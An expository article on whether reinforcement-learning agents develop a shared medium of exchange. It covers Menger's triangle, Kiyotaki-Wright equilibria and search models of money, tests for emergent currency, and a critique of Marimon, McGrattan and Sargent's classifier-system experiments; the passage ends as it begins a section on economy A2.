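# Emergent currencies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: do learning agents settle on a shared medium of exchange?

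## What would count as an emergent currency among learning agents?

An emergent currency is an object or a number that agents accept in trade because they have learned that other agents will accept it in turn. They do so without being required to by the environment's rules or rewarded for it by the designer. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its central concepts come from monetary economics, where people were already debating in the nineteenth century how traders could have come to accept money without a decree.

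### Learning alone and learning together

In reinforcement learning an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number that the agent receives after it acts. Its policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action open to it, and training shifts those probabilities toward actions that led to more reward. What agent $i$ tries to maximize is the discounted total

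$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i^t$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values the next period's reward relative to this period's. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today; with $\gamma = 0.5$ it counts for about 0.001. This matters a good deal for money. An agent that accepts something useless gets nothing at that moment, and the reward comes only when it spends the thing. An agent that discounts heavily, or that never happens to stumble on the later purchase, has no reason to accept.

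When several agents learn at once, the state of the environment and the rewards depend on what all of them do, so each agent's best action depends on what the others have learned so far. In the simulated Fruit Market of *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, some agents can discover a niche that other agents' behaviour has opened. Money is an extreme case, because accepting a useless object is a good policy only if enough other agents have learned to accept it, and they face the same problem.

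### Barter and the way around it

Barter, the direct exchange of one good for another, requires each party to have what the other wants, a condition called a double coincidence of wants. The economist Jevons illustrated the difficulty in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* with the case of Mademoiselle Zélie, a Paris singer who gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the receipts. Her share was three pigs, twenty-three turkeys, forty-four chickens, five thousand coconuts and a quantity of fruit. She could not eat much of it, and the fruit was fed to the pigs and poultry.

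Menger's 1892 essay *On the Origins of Money* describes a case in which barter fails. A needs something that B has, B needs something that C has, and C needs something that A has. All three could gain from trading, but no two of them can strike a bargain. Menger's solution relies on differences in the "saleableness" of goods, the ease with which an owner can dispose of them at a normal price. A trader who can't get what he needs directly does better to accept something more saleable than his own goods and trade that for what he needs. Economists call this indirect exchange, and the good he accepts in order to trade it again is a medium of exchange. Menger thought people would learn to do this by seeing others succeed, without any agreement or law.

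A medium of exchange is commodity money if at least some agents can also consume it, and fiat money if none can. Outside simulations, "fiat money" usually means state-backed money that nobody can redeem for gold or silver. Money can also serve as a unit of account, or numeraire, the common unit in which traders state prices. Jevons counted 4,950 exchange ratios among a hundred goods, one for every pair. Once traders choose one of the hundred as the measure, ninety-nine prices are enough.

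Menger's triangle makes a convenient small market for learning agents. In one version, apple growers get reward only from bread, bakers only from cheese, and cheesemakers only from apples. The agents meet in random pairs, and under barter they never trade. If there are also blue shells on the ground, which nobody can eat, a grower could buy bread with a shell, the baker could spend that shell on cheese, and the cheesemaker could spend it on apples, returning it to a grower.

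A currency is supplied if the designer builds its value or use into the environment or the rewards, for example through a rule that bakers may sell only for shells. The designer put the shells in the market above, but they are not a supplied currency because the agents have to discover what shells are good for.

### Three things called tokens

Researchers use "token" for things that work quite differently, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

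Suppose a grower can send the number 7 to a baker over a communication channel. The grower gives up nothing by sending it and can still send it to everyone else in the market. The number may carry information, such as a price, but sending it does not transfer ownership of anything.

Suppose instead that a grower can send the baker a token that the learning algorithm adds directly to the baker's reward. *MEDIATE* (2024) uses incentive tokens of this kind to encourage cooperation in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated. It derives token values that match the environment's own rewards. A baker would accept such a token even in the last trade before the simulation ended, because the token itself adds to the baker's reward.

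The baker gets no reward from receiving a blue shell. Its only value is what others will trade for it, and the grower who pays with it has one shell fewer. A baker who understood the situation would refuse the shell in the last trade of the simulation.

A currency doesn't need a physical form. A bank balance is a number, and a number can do everything a shell does if the environment keeps a ledger that lowers the payer's balance whenever it raises the payee's. The grower's 7 isn't currency because the grower gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver gains no claim on anybody.

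### Four tests

An object is a better candidate for an emergent currency the more of these conditions it meets:

1. *Acceptance without use.* Agents who cannot use the object accept it.
2. *Breadth.* They accept it from most partners and for most goods.
3. *Dependence.* Their acceptance falls when others stop accepting.
4. *Prices.* Goods have prices in it.

Shells pass the test of acceptance without use when a baker trades bread for a shell, even though shells themselves give it no reward. The trade does not count if the designer has added a small bonus for each shell an agent holds, because the baker is then rewarded for keeping the shell.

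A larger market, with twelve more trades, illustrates the breadth test. Growers gather shells and buy bread with them. Bakers have no use for shells but accept them to buy cheese from cheesemakers, who do have a use for them. The bakers are engaged in real indirect exchange, but the shells fail the test because they can be exchanged for only two of the fifteen goods and the cheesemakers do not resell them. The shells would pass if growers, cheesemakers and the other twelve trades all came to accept them for resale. There is no natural cutoff, and Menger held that money differs from other goods only in its degree of saleableness. Reporting an acceptance rate for each kind of agent and each good is therefore more informative than saying that "most" agents accept the object. The acceptance rate is the share of trading partners who will take the object.

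Dependence takes an experiment. Replace the cheesemakers in the triangle with agents who refuse shells, and let everyone else go on learning. Bakers who took shells only to buy cheese should give them up, and growers, who can no longer buy bread with shells, should follow. If the bakers carry on while shells pile up unspent, their acceptance rested on something else, perhaps a policy of agreeing to every offer that training never corrected. (The learning has to continue, or the agents have to be able to observe the refusals. A frozen policy that cannot register the change will not react to it whatever the reason for accepting was.)

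A currency passes the price test if it gives goods numerical prices. Shells pass if an apple costs about one shell, a loaf two and a cheese four, largely regardless of who is trading, because traders can then work out that a cheese is worth four apples. Shells fail if the world's rules allow only one-for-one swaps, though they may still be an excellent medium of exchange. An item can also measure value without being a medium of exchange. Jevons observed that money often serves as the measure of what people give and receive without passing from hand to hand, so agents could in principle quote prices in shells that they never trade.

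### Why a record of trades is not enough

Suppose a log records a shell passing from a grower to a baker nearly every time a loaf passes the other way. The bakers may be selling bread for shells. Or they may be giving bread to any grower who comes near, while the growers habitually drop shells at the same spot. The log would look the same in both cases, but only in the first would the bakers withhold bread if they received no shells.

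Researchers met this problem earlier in emergent communication, where agents develop their own signals during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signaling, where an agent's messages correlate with what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what another agent believes or does. They had pairs of agents play simple games with a new payoff table each round. The agents exchanged messages from a small vocabulary, then acted simultaneously. After training, the messages seemed meaningful. Speaker consistency, which measures how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action, was well above the level for random messages, and one agent seemed to announce its moves.

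Lowe and colleagues scrambled the channel throughout training, replacing each message with a random symbol so that no message could help the agents. In the games with two actions per player, speaker consistency was 0.198 with the scrambling and 0.202 without it. When they altered the messages in the unscrambled games, the partner's choice hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The consistency arose because the same network layers fed both the action and the message, so information about the coming action leaked into the message. With separate networks, it fell to 0.028. Signaling therefore doesn't guarantee communication, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also stresses, because the receiver may be ignoring the signals.

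A fairly direct counterpart to the scrambling in trade is to train a second population in which every shell disappears when an agent receives it, so nobody can pass one on. If bakers in that population accept shells as often as bakers in the ordinary market do, resale cannot explain why either group accepts them.

*Emergent Language* (2024) later changed the definition of positive listening to include cases where a receiver processes a message and then disregards it. That change may suit the study of language, but it should not carry over to money, because a baker who inspects a shell and turns it down has not accepted payment.

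A way to put a number on influence in a single encounter comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Take what agent $k$ actually did, substitute the other things it might have done in the same situation, and compute how agent $j$ would have responded to each. Averaging those responses, weighted by how likely $k$ was to act in each way, gives $j$'s behaviour as it would be if $j$ took no account of $k$. The influence of $k$ on $j$ is the gap between $j$'s actual probabilities and that average:

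$$c = D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\middle\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

$s^j$ is the situation as $j$ observes it, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a baker hands over bread with probability 0.9 when a grower offers a shell and 0.1 when the grower offers nothing, and growers offer a shell half the time. The baker's average probability of handing over bread is then 0.5, and the influence of offering a shell is about 0.37. If the baker hands over bread with probability 0.9 either way, the influence is zero, no matter how many shells the log records.

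Jaques and colleagues then added a bonus for this influence to the agents' reward. In two simulated social dilemmas, groups that included such agents collected more total reward than groups without the bonus. The bonus would spoil a study of emergent currency, because if the designer rewards growers for influencing bakers with shells, the agents have not come to use shells on their own. The measure should instead be used to analyze the agents after training.

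A baker who collects shells for the designer's bonus could have the same influence score as one who means to spend them on cheese. The two would respond differently to a change in the cheesemakers, whom they will meet in some later trade. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary the market as well as the offer in one encounter.

The simplest test is to remove the shells. If they serve as currency, trade should fall to its barter level, which is zero in the triangle. But Lowe and colleagues warned about the equivalent test for messages. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so agents may break down when messages are removed, even if the messages were useless. A population trained without shells from the start is a fairer comparison.

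Doubling the number of shells while keeping the quantity of goods the same would give sellers who care what a shell will buy a reason to raise their prices. If prices stayed the same after plenty of further learning, that would suggest the agents were following a fixed routine rather than responding to what shells can buy.

Pairing agents with new partners shows whether the convention extends beyond the agents who formed it. Agents that train together can develop a private code, a problem that *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) addresses for signals. The convention must also hold across roles. According to *Emergent Language*, if a word means one thing when an agent sends it and another when the same agent receives it, the agents have separate codes and no common language. Every trader in the triangle both buys and sells, so a shell has to be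 worth the same to it in both roles. Incumbents should accept shells from strangers, and newcomers who have never seen a shell should learn to accept them because the incumbents do.

### A remedy for barter or a record of debts

All of this treats money as the answer to Menger's triangle. *The Credit Theory of Money* (Innes, 1914) sets out an old objection to that starting point. It argues that a sale is the exchange of a commodity for a credit, and that coins and notes are tokens of somebody's debt. Innes wrote that "the eye has never seen, nor the hand touched a dollar," because the monetary unit is an abstract measure, like the foot or the hour.

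Part of the dispute is about history. An essay in Law and History Review restates the anthropologist David Graeber's argument, which drew on Caroline Humphrey's work, that there is no evidence that money grew out of barter and a great deal of evidence that it did not. A reply to Graeber on Mises Wire, an outlet sympathetic to Menger's school, cites a prisoner-of-war camp whose inmates began with barter and soon had a money of their own. Graeber answered that the prisoners already knew what money was. Agents that start from random policies have no such knowledge, so if they move from barter to a common medium, they show that traders with no experience of money can do so, which the camp could not show. This would not establish whether any human society did the same.

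Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025) applied the objection to simulations in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*. They reviewed agent-based models of "the emergence of money" and concluded that most of them illustrate Menger's story, in which one good from a preset list becomes the one everybody accepts. Models that descend from the Kiyotaki-Wright model, an economic theory of specialized traders who meet at random, equate money with a medium of exchange. Of the five families of models they compared, four included the double coincidence of wants and none included the unit of account. They would rather know how a community agrees on any standard for quantifying value, and they point out that such standards also existed where markets mattered little, as in the temple-palace complexes of Sumer.

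This criticism has some merit, because a designer who builds a world in which no two agents want each other's goods has already decided what money is for. But a defender can answer that the agents still had to find the solution without any hint from the rules or rewards, and that a model can show that a mechanism works without describing how money arose historically. Ferraciolli and Araújo accept part of the criticism. They write that the standard criticism of the barter story "only partially hits its mark", because views within mainstream economics vary so much, and they tell critics of modeling to formalize the mechanisms they prefer instead of dismissing models as useless abstractions.

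A defender might also cite an account by Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018). It holds that a thing is money because it works as money in a given society, not because an authority declared it so. Shells that work as money would then be money wherever they came from. But the same account holds that money solves the problem of the double coincidence of wants, which is what the critics dispute, so it helps the defender less than it seems to.

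The four tests also lean toward treating money as a medium of exchange rather than as credit, though transferable debt can pass them. A baker who has no use for apples can give a grower bread in return for a promise of apples, then trade that promise for cheese to a cheesemaker, who collects the apples. If such promises circulate widely and goods are priced in them, they are as much a currency as shells are. But a population that records every debt in one common unit and never passes a claim from one agent to another would pass only the price test, even though a credit theorist would say that it already had money. The price test therefore matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, and the models that Ferraciolli and Araújo reviewed have the least to offer on it.

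## When does it pay an agent to accept something it cannot use?

Whether an agent benefits from accepting an object it cannot use depends on how patient the agent is and how many others will accept the object in turn. Most of this logic appears even in a very small model.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a trader can make a good at a cost $c$ and sell it for a token. In each later period it meets a seller of something it wants with probability $m$, and that seller takes the token with probability $a$. If the seller does, the trader gets a good worth $u$ to it. Otherwise it keeps the token and tries again next period. With $b$ for the discount factor, the value $V$ of holding a token is

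$$V = b\,[\,m a u + (1 - m a)V\,]$$

because by the next period the trader has either spent the token or still has it. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{b\,m\,a\,u}{1 - b(1 - m a)}$$

The trader should accept the token if $V$ is at least $c$, which works out as

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{c\,(1-b)}{b\,m\,(u-c)}$$

Here $a$ is the acceptance rate, which Kiyotaki and Wright (1992), in *Acceptability*, treat as their version of Menger's saleableness.

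Take $u = 10$, $c = 4$ and $m = 1/3$. The acceptance rate that makes the token worth taking then depends heavily on patience:

| Discount factor | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | no rate is enough |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the trader should accept the token even though roughly nine in ten sellers will refuse it and the trader can expect to carry it for about 28 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the trader should refuse it, because the token would be worth only 2.5 even if every seller took it, and the trader gives up 4 to get it.

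With a discount factor of 0.95, there are two stable outcomes: either everybody accepts the token and it is worth 8.6, or nobody does and it is worth nothing. The tipping point between them is an acceptance rate of 10.5%. If 12% of sellers accept, the others would gain by joining them, and each one that joins makes the token more valuable. At 9%, the sellers who accept would do better to stop, and the rate falls to zero. At exactly 10.5%, sellers have no reason to change, but any small disturbance would start the rate moving. Agents that begin by accepting or refusing at random start at 50%, which is above the tipping point only if the discount factor is above 0.8.

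This illustration ignores everything the trader does after its purchase, including any tokens it earns later. Including these later events would not change the threshold, because a trader for whom one token is only just worth taking would gain nothing from later ones either.

The model also has no last period, and this matters more. If everyone knew when the market would close, nobody would accept a token in the final period, so a token received one period earlier would be worthless too, and so on back to the first period. A random closing date is less of a problem. If the market survives each period with probability 0.9, the trader should multiply its discount factor by 0.9, which raises the threshold from 0.105 to about 0.34.

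### An economy with three goods

With a single token, the only question is whether agents accept it. If several ordinary goods could serve as the medium of exchange, the question is also which one agents choose. In *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Kiyotaki and Wright (1989) built an economy in which that choice depends partly on the goods' own properties and partly on what agents believe about each other.

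The economy is Menger's triangle with storage costs. Type 1 agents eat only good 1 and produce good 2, type 2 agents eat only good 2 and produce good 3, and type 3 agents eat only good 3 and produce good 1. There are equal numbers of each type. An agent can store only one unit of one good, and incurs a storage cost each period. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture with code that simulates this economy, sets the costs at 0.1 for good 1, 1 for good 2 and 20 for good 3. Each period the agents meet in random pairs and swap their goods one for one if both agree. An agent that gets the good it eats consumes it at once, gains $u$, and makes a new unit of the good it produces.

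If every agent accepted only the good it consumes, nobody would ever trade. Type 2 has the most obvious reason to accept something else, since it holds good 3, which costs the most to store. When it meets a type 3 agent, which wants good 3 and holds good 1, it can take good 1, save 19.9 a period in storage costs, and later trade good 1 to a type 1 agent for good 2. If this is the only indirect exchange, good 1 serves as money and the economy is in the fundamental equilibrium, a stable trading pattern in which agents accept only what they consume or what is cheaper to store than the good they hold.

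In the speculative equilibrium type 1 agents also accept good 3, though it costs them more to store than the good 2 they give up for it. They take it because it is easier to trade on: every type 3 agent wants good 3 and has good 1 to offer. The two patterns leave the agents holding different goods:

| | Fundamental equilibrium | Speculative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | good 2: 100% | good 2: 70.7%; good 3: 29.3% |
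| Type 2 | good 1: 50%; good 3: 50% | good 1: 58.6%; good 3: 41.4% |
| Type 3 | good 1: 100% | good 1: 100% |

Which pattern holds comes down to one decision. A type 1 agent holding good 2 meets a type 2 agent that offers good 3 for it. Accepting adds 20 − 1 = 19 to its storage bill for the period. If it refuses and keeps good 2, it can get good 1 next period only from a type 2 agent that happens to hold good 1. If it takes good 3, it can get good 1 from a type 3 agent that holds good 1. So the comparison involves two shares: $h_3$, the share of type 3 agents holding good 1, and $h_2$, the share of type 2 agents holding good 1. A third of all partners belong to each type, and speculation pays if

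$$s_3 - s_2 \;<\; b\,\frac{u}{3}\,(h_3 - h_2)$$

where $s_3$ and $s_2$ are the storage costs of goods 3 and 2. When nobody speculates, $h_3$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so holding good 3 raises the chance of getting good 1 by (1 − 0.5)/3, or one in six. With a discount factor close to 1, that is worth 16.7 if $u$ is 100. This is less than 19, so type 1 should refuse. If $u$ is 500 it is worth 83.3, and type 1 should accept.

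The notation for this condition is easy to misread. *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) writes the two shares with symbols that elsewhere in the paper stand for type 1's own holdings, and QuantEcon uses the same notation. If the symbols meant type 1's holdings here too, the difference would be negative and speculation would never be worthwhile, however large $u$ was.

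The shares change once type 1 agents start speculating. Fewer of them then hold good 2, so type 2 agents take longer to spend good 1 and more of them hold it at any moment. The difference $h_3 - h_2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.414. At $u = 500$ speculation is still worthwhile, with a gain of 69. At $u = 125$ the gain falls from 20.8 when no type 1 agents speculate to 17.3 when all of them do, which takes it below the cost of 19.

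*More on money as a medium of exchange* (Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) shows that, with these storage costs, some type 1 agents accept good 3 and the rest refuse when $u$ is between about 114 and 138. The share that accepts is $(1-2d)/d^2$, where $d = 3(s_3 - s_2)/(bu)$, or about 42% at $u = 125$. The paper also finds equilibria in which the goods that serve as money change in a cycle, even though tastes and costs stay the same. An economy would probably never settle into the mixed pattern, though. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) cites a proof by Renero that no equilibrium path leads to a mixed steady state from any starting point.

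Good 3 becomes less attractive to each type 1 agent as other type 1 agents accept it, whereas a token in the small model becomes more attractive as more agents accept it. Type 1 speculators don't need one another, because they sell to type 3 agents, who want to eat good 3. Patience also matters less than in the small model, because a speculator bears the extra storage cost period by period and can expect its reward soon. At $u = 500$, the speculative pattern is stable for any discount factor above about 0.28.

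By the tests set out earlier, the fundamental equilibrium is weaker evidence of money than it looks. Type 2 agents do accept good 1, which they can't eat, and good 1 is traded for both of the other goods. But accepting it also greatly reduces their storage costs, and Kehoe and colleagues note that it is type 2's best choice whether or not type 1 speculates. An agent that had learned only to avoid goods with high storage costs would make the same trade. Type 1's acceptance of good 3 can't be explained that way, because it raises type 1's storage costs. Learners that reached the speculative equilibrium would therefore be stronger evidence of money than learners that reached the fundamental one.

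Beliefs have more influence if the production pattern is reversed, so that type 1 produces good 3, type 2 good 1 and type 3 good 2. With storage costs of 1, 4 and 9 and $u = 100$, both kinds of equilibrium exist in the same economy, so the properties of the goods do not determine which one the agents reach. In the fundamental equilibrium, type 3 agents trade good 2 for good 1, which has a lower storage cost. In the speculative one, they refuse good 1 because good 2 is easier to trade away, and type 2 agents trade good 1, which has the lowest storage cost, for good 3, which has the highest.

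### A token that nobody can eat

The 1989 economy also has equilibria in which fiat money circulates. Aiyagari and Wallace (1991) extended this to any number of goods in *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model*. They proved that there is always a steady state in which everyone accepts some object that has the lowest storage cost or ties for the lowest. If fiat money is such an object, there is always a steady state in which it is used.

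Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, gave the problem a simpler form, which Rupert, Schindler and colleagues (2000), in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, restate with a cost of production added. Agents can't store goods, so only money can pass from hand to hand. A fraction $M$ of the agents start with one unit of money each, and an agent that holds money cannot produce until it has spent it. When an agent meets someone who has what it wants, the chance that this other agent also wants its good is $y$. Money is worth accepting if others accept it at a rate above

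$$y + \frac{r\,c}{(1-M)(u-c)}$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, equal to $(1-b)/b$ in the small model, and the unit of time is such that an agent meets on average one owner of a wanted good per unit. Without barter, $y$ is zero and the formula is the small model's threshold in other symbols. Barter raises the threshold by exactly $y$, because an agent that takes money gives up its chance to barter until it has spent it. In the original 1993 version production is free, so money is worth taking only if it is easier to pass on than an ordinary good. The outcomes are the familiar ones: nobody accepts, everybody accepts, or agents accept with probability $y$ and are indifferent.

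The middle outcome depends partly on the rule that money holders can't produce. Rupert and colleagues also solve a version in which they can. If production is also free in that version, an agent loses nothing by taking money, so any chance of spending it is enough reason to accept it, and only the two extreme outcomes remain.

Money can be too plentiful, because each agent holding it is one fewer seller. With no barter, $u = 10$, $c = 4$ and a discount factor of 0.95, universal acceptance stops being an equilibrium once more than about 96% of agents hold money. Trade is most frequent when half of the agents hold money. *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (1989) proves that fiat money can keep its value in a market with many goods despite storage costs, transaction costs and taxes on its use. Rupert and colleagues show that nobody accepts money if holding it is costly enough, and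 nobody spends it if holding it is rewarding enough. A designer who rewards agents for every token they hold could therefore stop the tokens from circulating.

All of this assumes that agents cannot keep track of one another's past trades. If trading histories are public, agents can follow the rule "produce for anyone who wants your good, as long as everyone else has always done so", and fall back on barter after the first violation. If they are patient enough, nobody gains by breaking the rule. This works better than money, because no trade fails for lack of a token, and it makes money unnecessary. It is close to the credit that Innes had in mind.

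Agents can sometimes sustain production for one another without a currency even when each knows only its own past encounters. In a small group, an agent that meets a refusal can stop producing for everyone else, and those it refuses can do the same, until the breakdown reaches the agent that started it. That prospect can deter the first refusal. In a very large population, the breakdown never gets back to that agent. An experiment with a handful of agents that remember their past encounters may therefore fail to produce a currency because the agents don't need one.

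### From partial to full acceptance

Proving that a steady state exists does not show how an economy would reach it. Bonetto and Iacopetta computed paths for the three-good economy with fiat money added. Government agents confiscate money from random holders and spend it on goods, a simple stand-in for inflation. The calculation starts with a guess at everyone's trading rules over time and computes how holdings change under them. It then works backward from the final steady state to find what each object is worth to each type of agent at every moment, and revises the rules to match. When a revision changes nothing, the path is an equilibrium.

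On one such path, type 1 agents at first prefer good 2 to money, and type 2 agents prefer good 1 to money. By the end, every type prefers money to any good it might store, and type 1 agents have also begun to speculate in good 3. Acceptance of money spreads because agents' holdings shift, making some goods harder to trade on and money relatively more useful. Higher confiscation rates delay this spread.

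The same starting point can lead to different outcomes. When 30% of agents hold money and the confiscation rate is between 5% and 9%, everyone prefers money to goods in one steady state, while in another type 2 agents will not give up good 1 for money. Bonetto and Iacopetta also describe two economies with the same parameters and initial holdings that reach different steady states because the agents' expectations of each other differ between the two.

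None of these agents learn. Each knows the initial holdings and correctly foresees the market's whole path, so when an agent begins to accept money, it is responding to a change it had expected all along. A learner would have to try the token to find out what it is worth, and we can't predict from this kind of theory whether it would try often enough.

### One unit for one unit

Agents in the 1989 economy swap one unit for one unit, and those in the 1993 version pay one unit of money for one good. How readily agents accept an object can vary, but the terms of trade are fixed, so neither economy could pass the price test whatever its agents did.

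In 1995, Shi and, separately, Trejos and Wright made goods divisible, so that a buyer and a seller can bargain over how much a token buys. Rupert and colleagues work through a version without barter. If the buyer and seller agree on a quantity $q$ for one token, each unit costs $1/q$ tokens. When they have equal bargaining power, sellers produce less than would be best for everyone, because they can spend the token only later and they discount what it will buy.

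In the simplest case buyers make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Suppose a quantity $q$ is worth $\sqrt{q}$ to the buyer and costs the seller $q$, and let $r$ be 0.05. Then $q$ solves

$$r\,q = (1-M)(\sqrt{q} - q)$$

If 45% of agents hold tokens, a token buys 0.84 units and the price is about 1.19. If 90% do, a token buys only 0.44 units and the price is 2.25. With fewer sellers, a token takes longer to spend, and sellers give less for it. Doubling the tokens therefore nearly doubles the price, which is the kind of response the test with extra shells is designed to detect. But the goods in this model differ only in who wants them, so they all have the same price, and agents could never learn relative prices, such as a cheese being worth four apples.

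## Can agents that learn by trial and error discover money?

Kiyotaki and Wright's agents know what everyone else holds and choose the best response. In 1990 Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent replaced them with agents that know almost nothing, not even which good they can eat or what it costs to store one. These agents experience utility when they eat and costs when they store, and they track which decisions turned out well. Marimon and colleagues reported that trade settled into an equilibrium of the theory in most of their economies, even when the agents started with random rules. QuantEcon has since rebuilt the experiment in open code and shows many of the paper's figures beside its own, so readers can check what the agents learned.

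Most of the economies are versions of the three-good triangle with storage costs, with 50 agents of each type. After each meeting, an agent also decides whether to eat or keep the good it holds. It may eat a good that gives it no utility, and whenever it eats, it immediately produces a new unit of its own good at no cost. Each agent's objective is its long-run average payoff, so there is no discount factor.

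### Rules that compete

Each agent decides with a classifier system, a learning method that the computer scientist John Holland introduced. The system is a list of if-then rules, each with a score called its strength. The rules use two-digit codes for goods, with 10 for good 1, 01 for good 2 and 00 for good 3. The wildcard `#` matches either digit, so `0#` covers every good except good 1 and `##` covers all of them. A trading rule lists the agent's own good first and then its partner's. Under the rule `01 10 → trade`, for example, an agent that holds good 2 trades if its partner holds good 1. There are 72 possible trading rules and 12 possible eating rules, which determine whether the agent eats or keeps what it has.

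Several rules usually fit the same situation, and an auction selects the strongest. In the simplest economies, agents start with all 84 rules at strength zero. They never pick a weaker rule at random, so they try a new rule only when the ones they have been using become weaker than the new one.

Strengths change through a chain of payments called the bucket brigade:

1. The eating rule that the agent used receives the period's payoff, which is the utility of any meal minus the storage cost.
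2. That eating rule pays a share of its strength to the trading rule the agent used just before it.
3. The trading rule pays a share of its strength to the eating rule from the period before, which left the agent with the good it brought to the meeting.

In this way, the reward from a meal can pass back, one step at a time, to the trades that led to it. In the rebuild of the first economy, a trading rule without wildcards gives up 5% of its strength, and an eating rule without wildcards gives up 50%. Rules with wildcards give up somewhat less.

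A rule's strength $S$ is a running average of what it receives minus what it pays. After its $n$th use, counting from one, it becomes

$$S_{n+1} = S_n + \frac{1}{n}\,(\text{receipts} - \text{payment} - S_n)$$

Holland originally made each rule's strength a running total. Marimon and colleagues made it an average so that it could converge. As a side effect, a rule's first experience replaces its starting strength entirely, while its hundredth has a weight of only 1%. A trading rule's strength doesn't change when the partner turns down an offer, so agents learn nothing from failed offers.

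Listing every rule is practical only when there are few goods. In the other economies, agents start with random rules, and a genetic algorithm creates new ones. It picks strong, often-used rules as parents, cuts and recombines the strings of symbols that encode them, and occasionally changes a symbol. Each new rule replaces a similar one that is weak or rarely used. The algorithm's chance of running falls over time, from 10% at period 200 to about 3% at period 2,000. Separate steps add a rule when no existing rule fits the situation, or when the agent has never had an alternative to compare.

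### From a meal back to a trade

In economy A1, the storage costs are 0.1, 1 and 20, and a meal is worth 100. For example, a type 2 agent, which eats good 2 and makes good 3, might swap good 3 for good 1 and keep it overnight. If it meets a type 1 agent in the next period, it can trade good 1 for good 2 and eat.

Eating good 2 brings 100, less 20 for storing the new unit of good 3, so the rule for eating it receives 80. This rule passes on 50% of its strength, so its strength settles where 80 covers both the strength and the amount passed on, at 80/1.5, or about 53. It passes about 27 to the rule that traded good 1 for good 2. That rule settles at about 25 and passes 5% of its strength, about 1.3, to the rule that kept good 1 overnight. Keeping good 1 costs 0.1, so that rule's strength can't settle above about 0.8. It passes half of its strength, at most about 0.4, to the rule that accepted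 good 1.

So a meal worth 100 adds at most 0.4 to the value the agent assigns to accepting money. The storage saving has a much larger effect. If the agent refuses good 1 and keeps good 3, it loses 20 to storage, and by the same arithmetic the refusing rule has a strength of about −6. The agent would learn to accept good 1 even if the later meal added nothing to that value.

This arithmetic predicts a strength of 66 for type 1's rule "if I hold good 1, eat it", close to the 66.2 at the end of QuantEcon's run. But QuantEcon's rebuild links periods incorrectly. All 50 agents of a type share one set of rules, and the code stores only the last eating decision for the whole type. The payment in step 3 therefore usually goes to a rule that a different agent used a moment earlier, so the decision to keep good 1 gets no particular credit for what the agent later trades it for.

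### Good 1 becomes money

Economy A1 still reaches the fundamental equilibrium almost at once when agents start with the complete list of rules. After 1,000 periods in QuantEcon's run, type 1 agents always held good 2, type 3 agents always held good 1, and type 2 agents held good 1 53% of the time. The theoretical share for type 2 agents is 50%, and Marimon and colleagues reported 50.6%. Type 2 agents traded good 3 for good 1 and later traded good 1 for good 2, so good 1 served as a medium of exchange.

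But agents that wanted only food and low storage costs would trade exactly the same way, so this is the weaker kind of evidence for money. Type 2's acceptance of good 1 would probably fail the dependence test too, since good 1 would have a lower storage cost than good 3 even if nobody would take it.

Money is harder for agents to discover when they start from random rules. In the run QuantEcon shows, each type held only its own product at period 1,000, so there was no money. By period 2,000, type 2 agents held good 1 47.8% of the time, and the holdings matched the fundamental equilibrium. According to QuantEcon, other random starts sometimes fail to produce the necessary rules within 2,000 periods, which leaves the economy with little trade. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

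At period 1,000 of this run, no two agents wanted each other's goods, yet agents ate the good they wanted 15 times. Each of those meals must have come from an agent that traded its product for a good it had no use for, ate that good, and made its product again. This pattern is not visible in the holdings. The giver lost nothing, because neither making a product nor eating a useless good carried a penalty. Under these conditions, agents can get the goods they want without money, even when no two of them want each other's goods.

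These gifts seem to have continued after good 1 began to circulate. The fundamental equilibrium should produce about 25 meals a period, and the ten periods QuantEcon printed from the run with the complete list averaged 25.4. The run from random rules had 41 meals at both period 1,800 and period 2,000. If type 3 agents were also giving good 1 to type 1 agents in return for good 2 and then eating the good 2, the expected number would be 42. Holdings would be the same either way, so matching the theory's holdings does not show that the agents traded as they do in the theory. Adding a production cost would remove this loophole.

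### Why nobody speculated

Economy A2 raises the value of a meal from 100 to 500. At that value, type 1 agents should speculate by accepting good 3, which would be stronger evidence of learned money than anything in A1.

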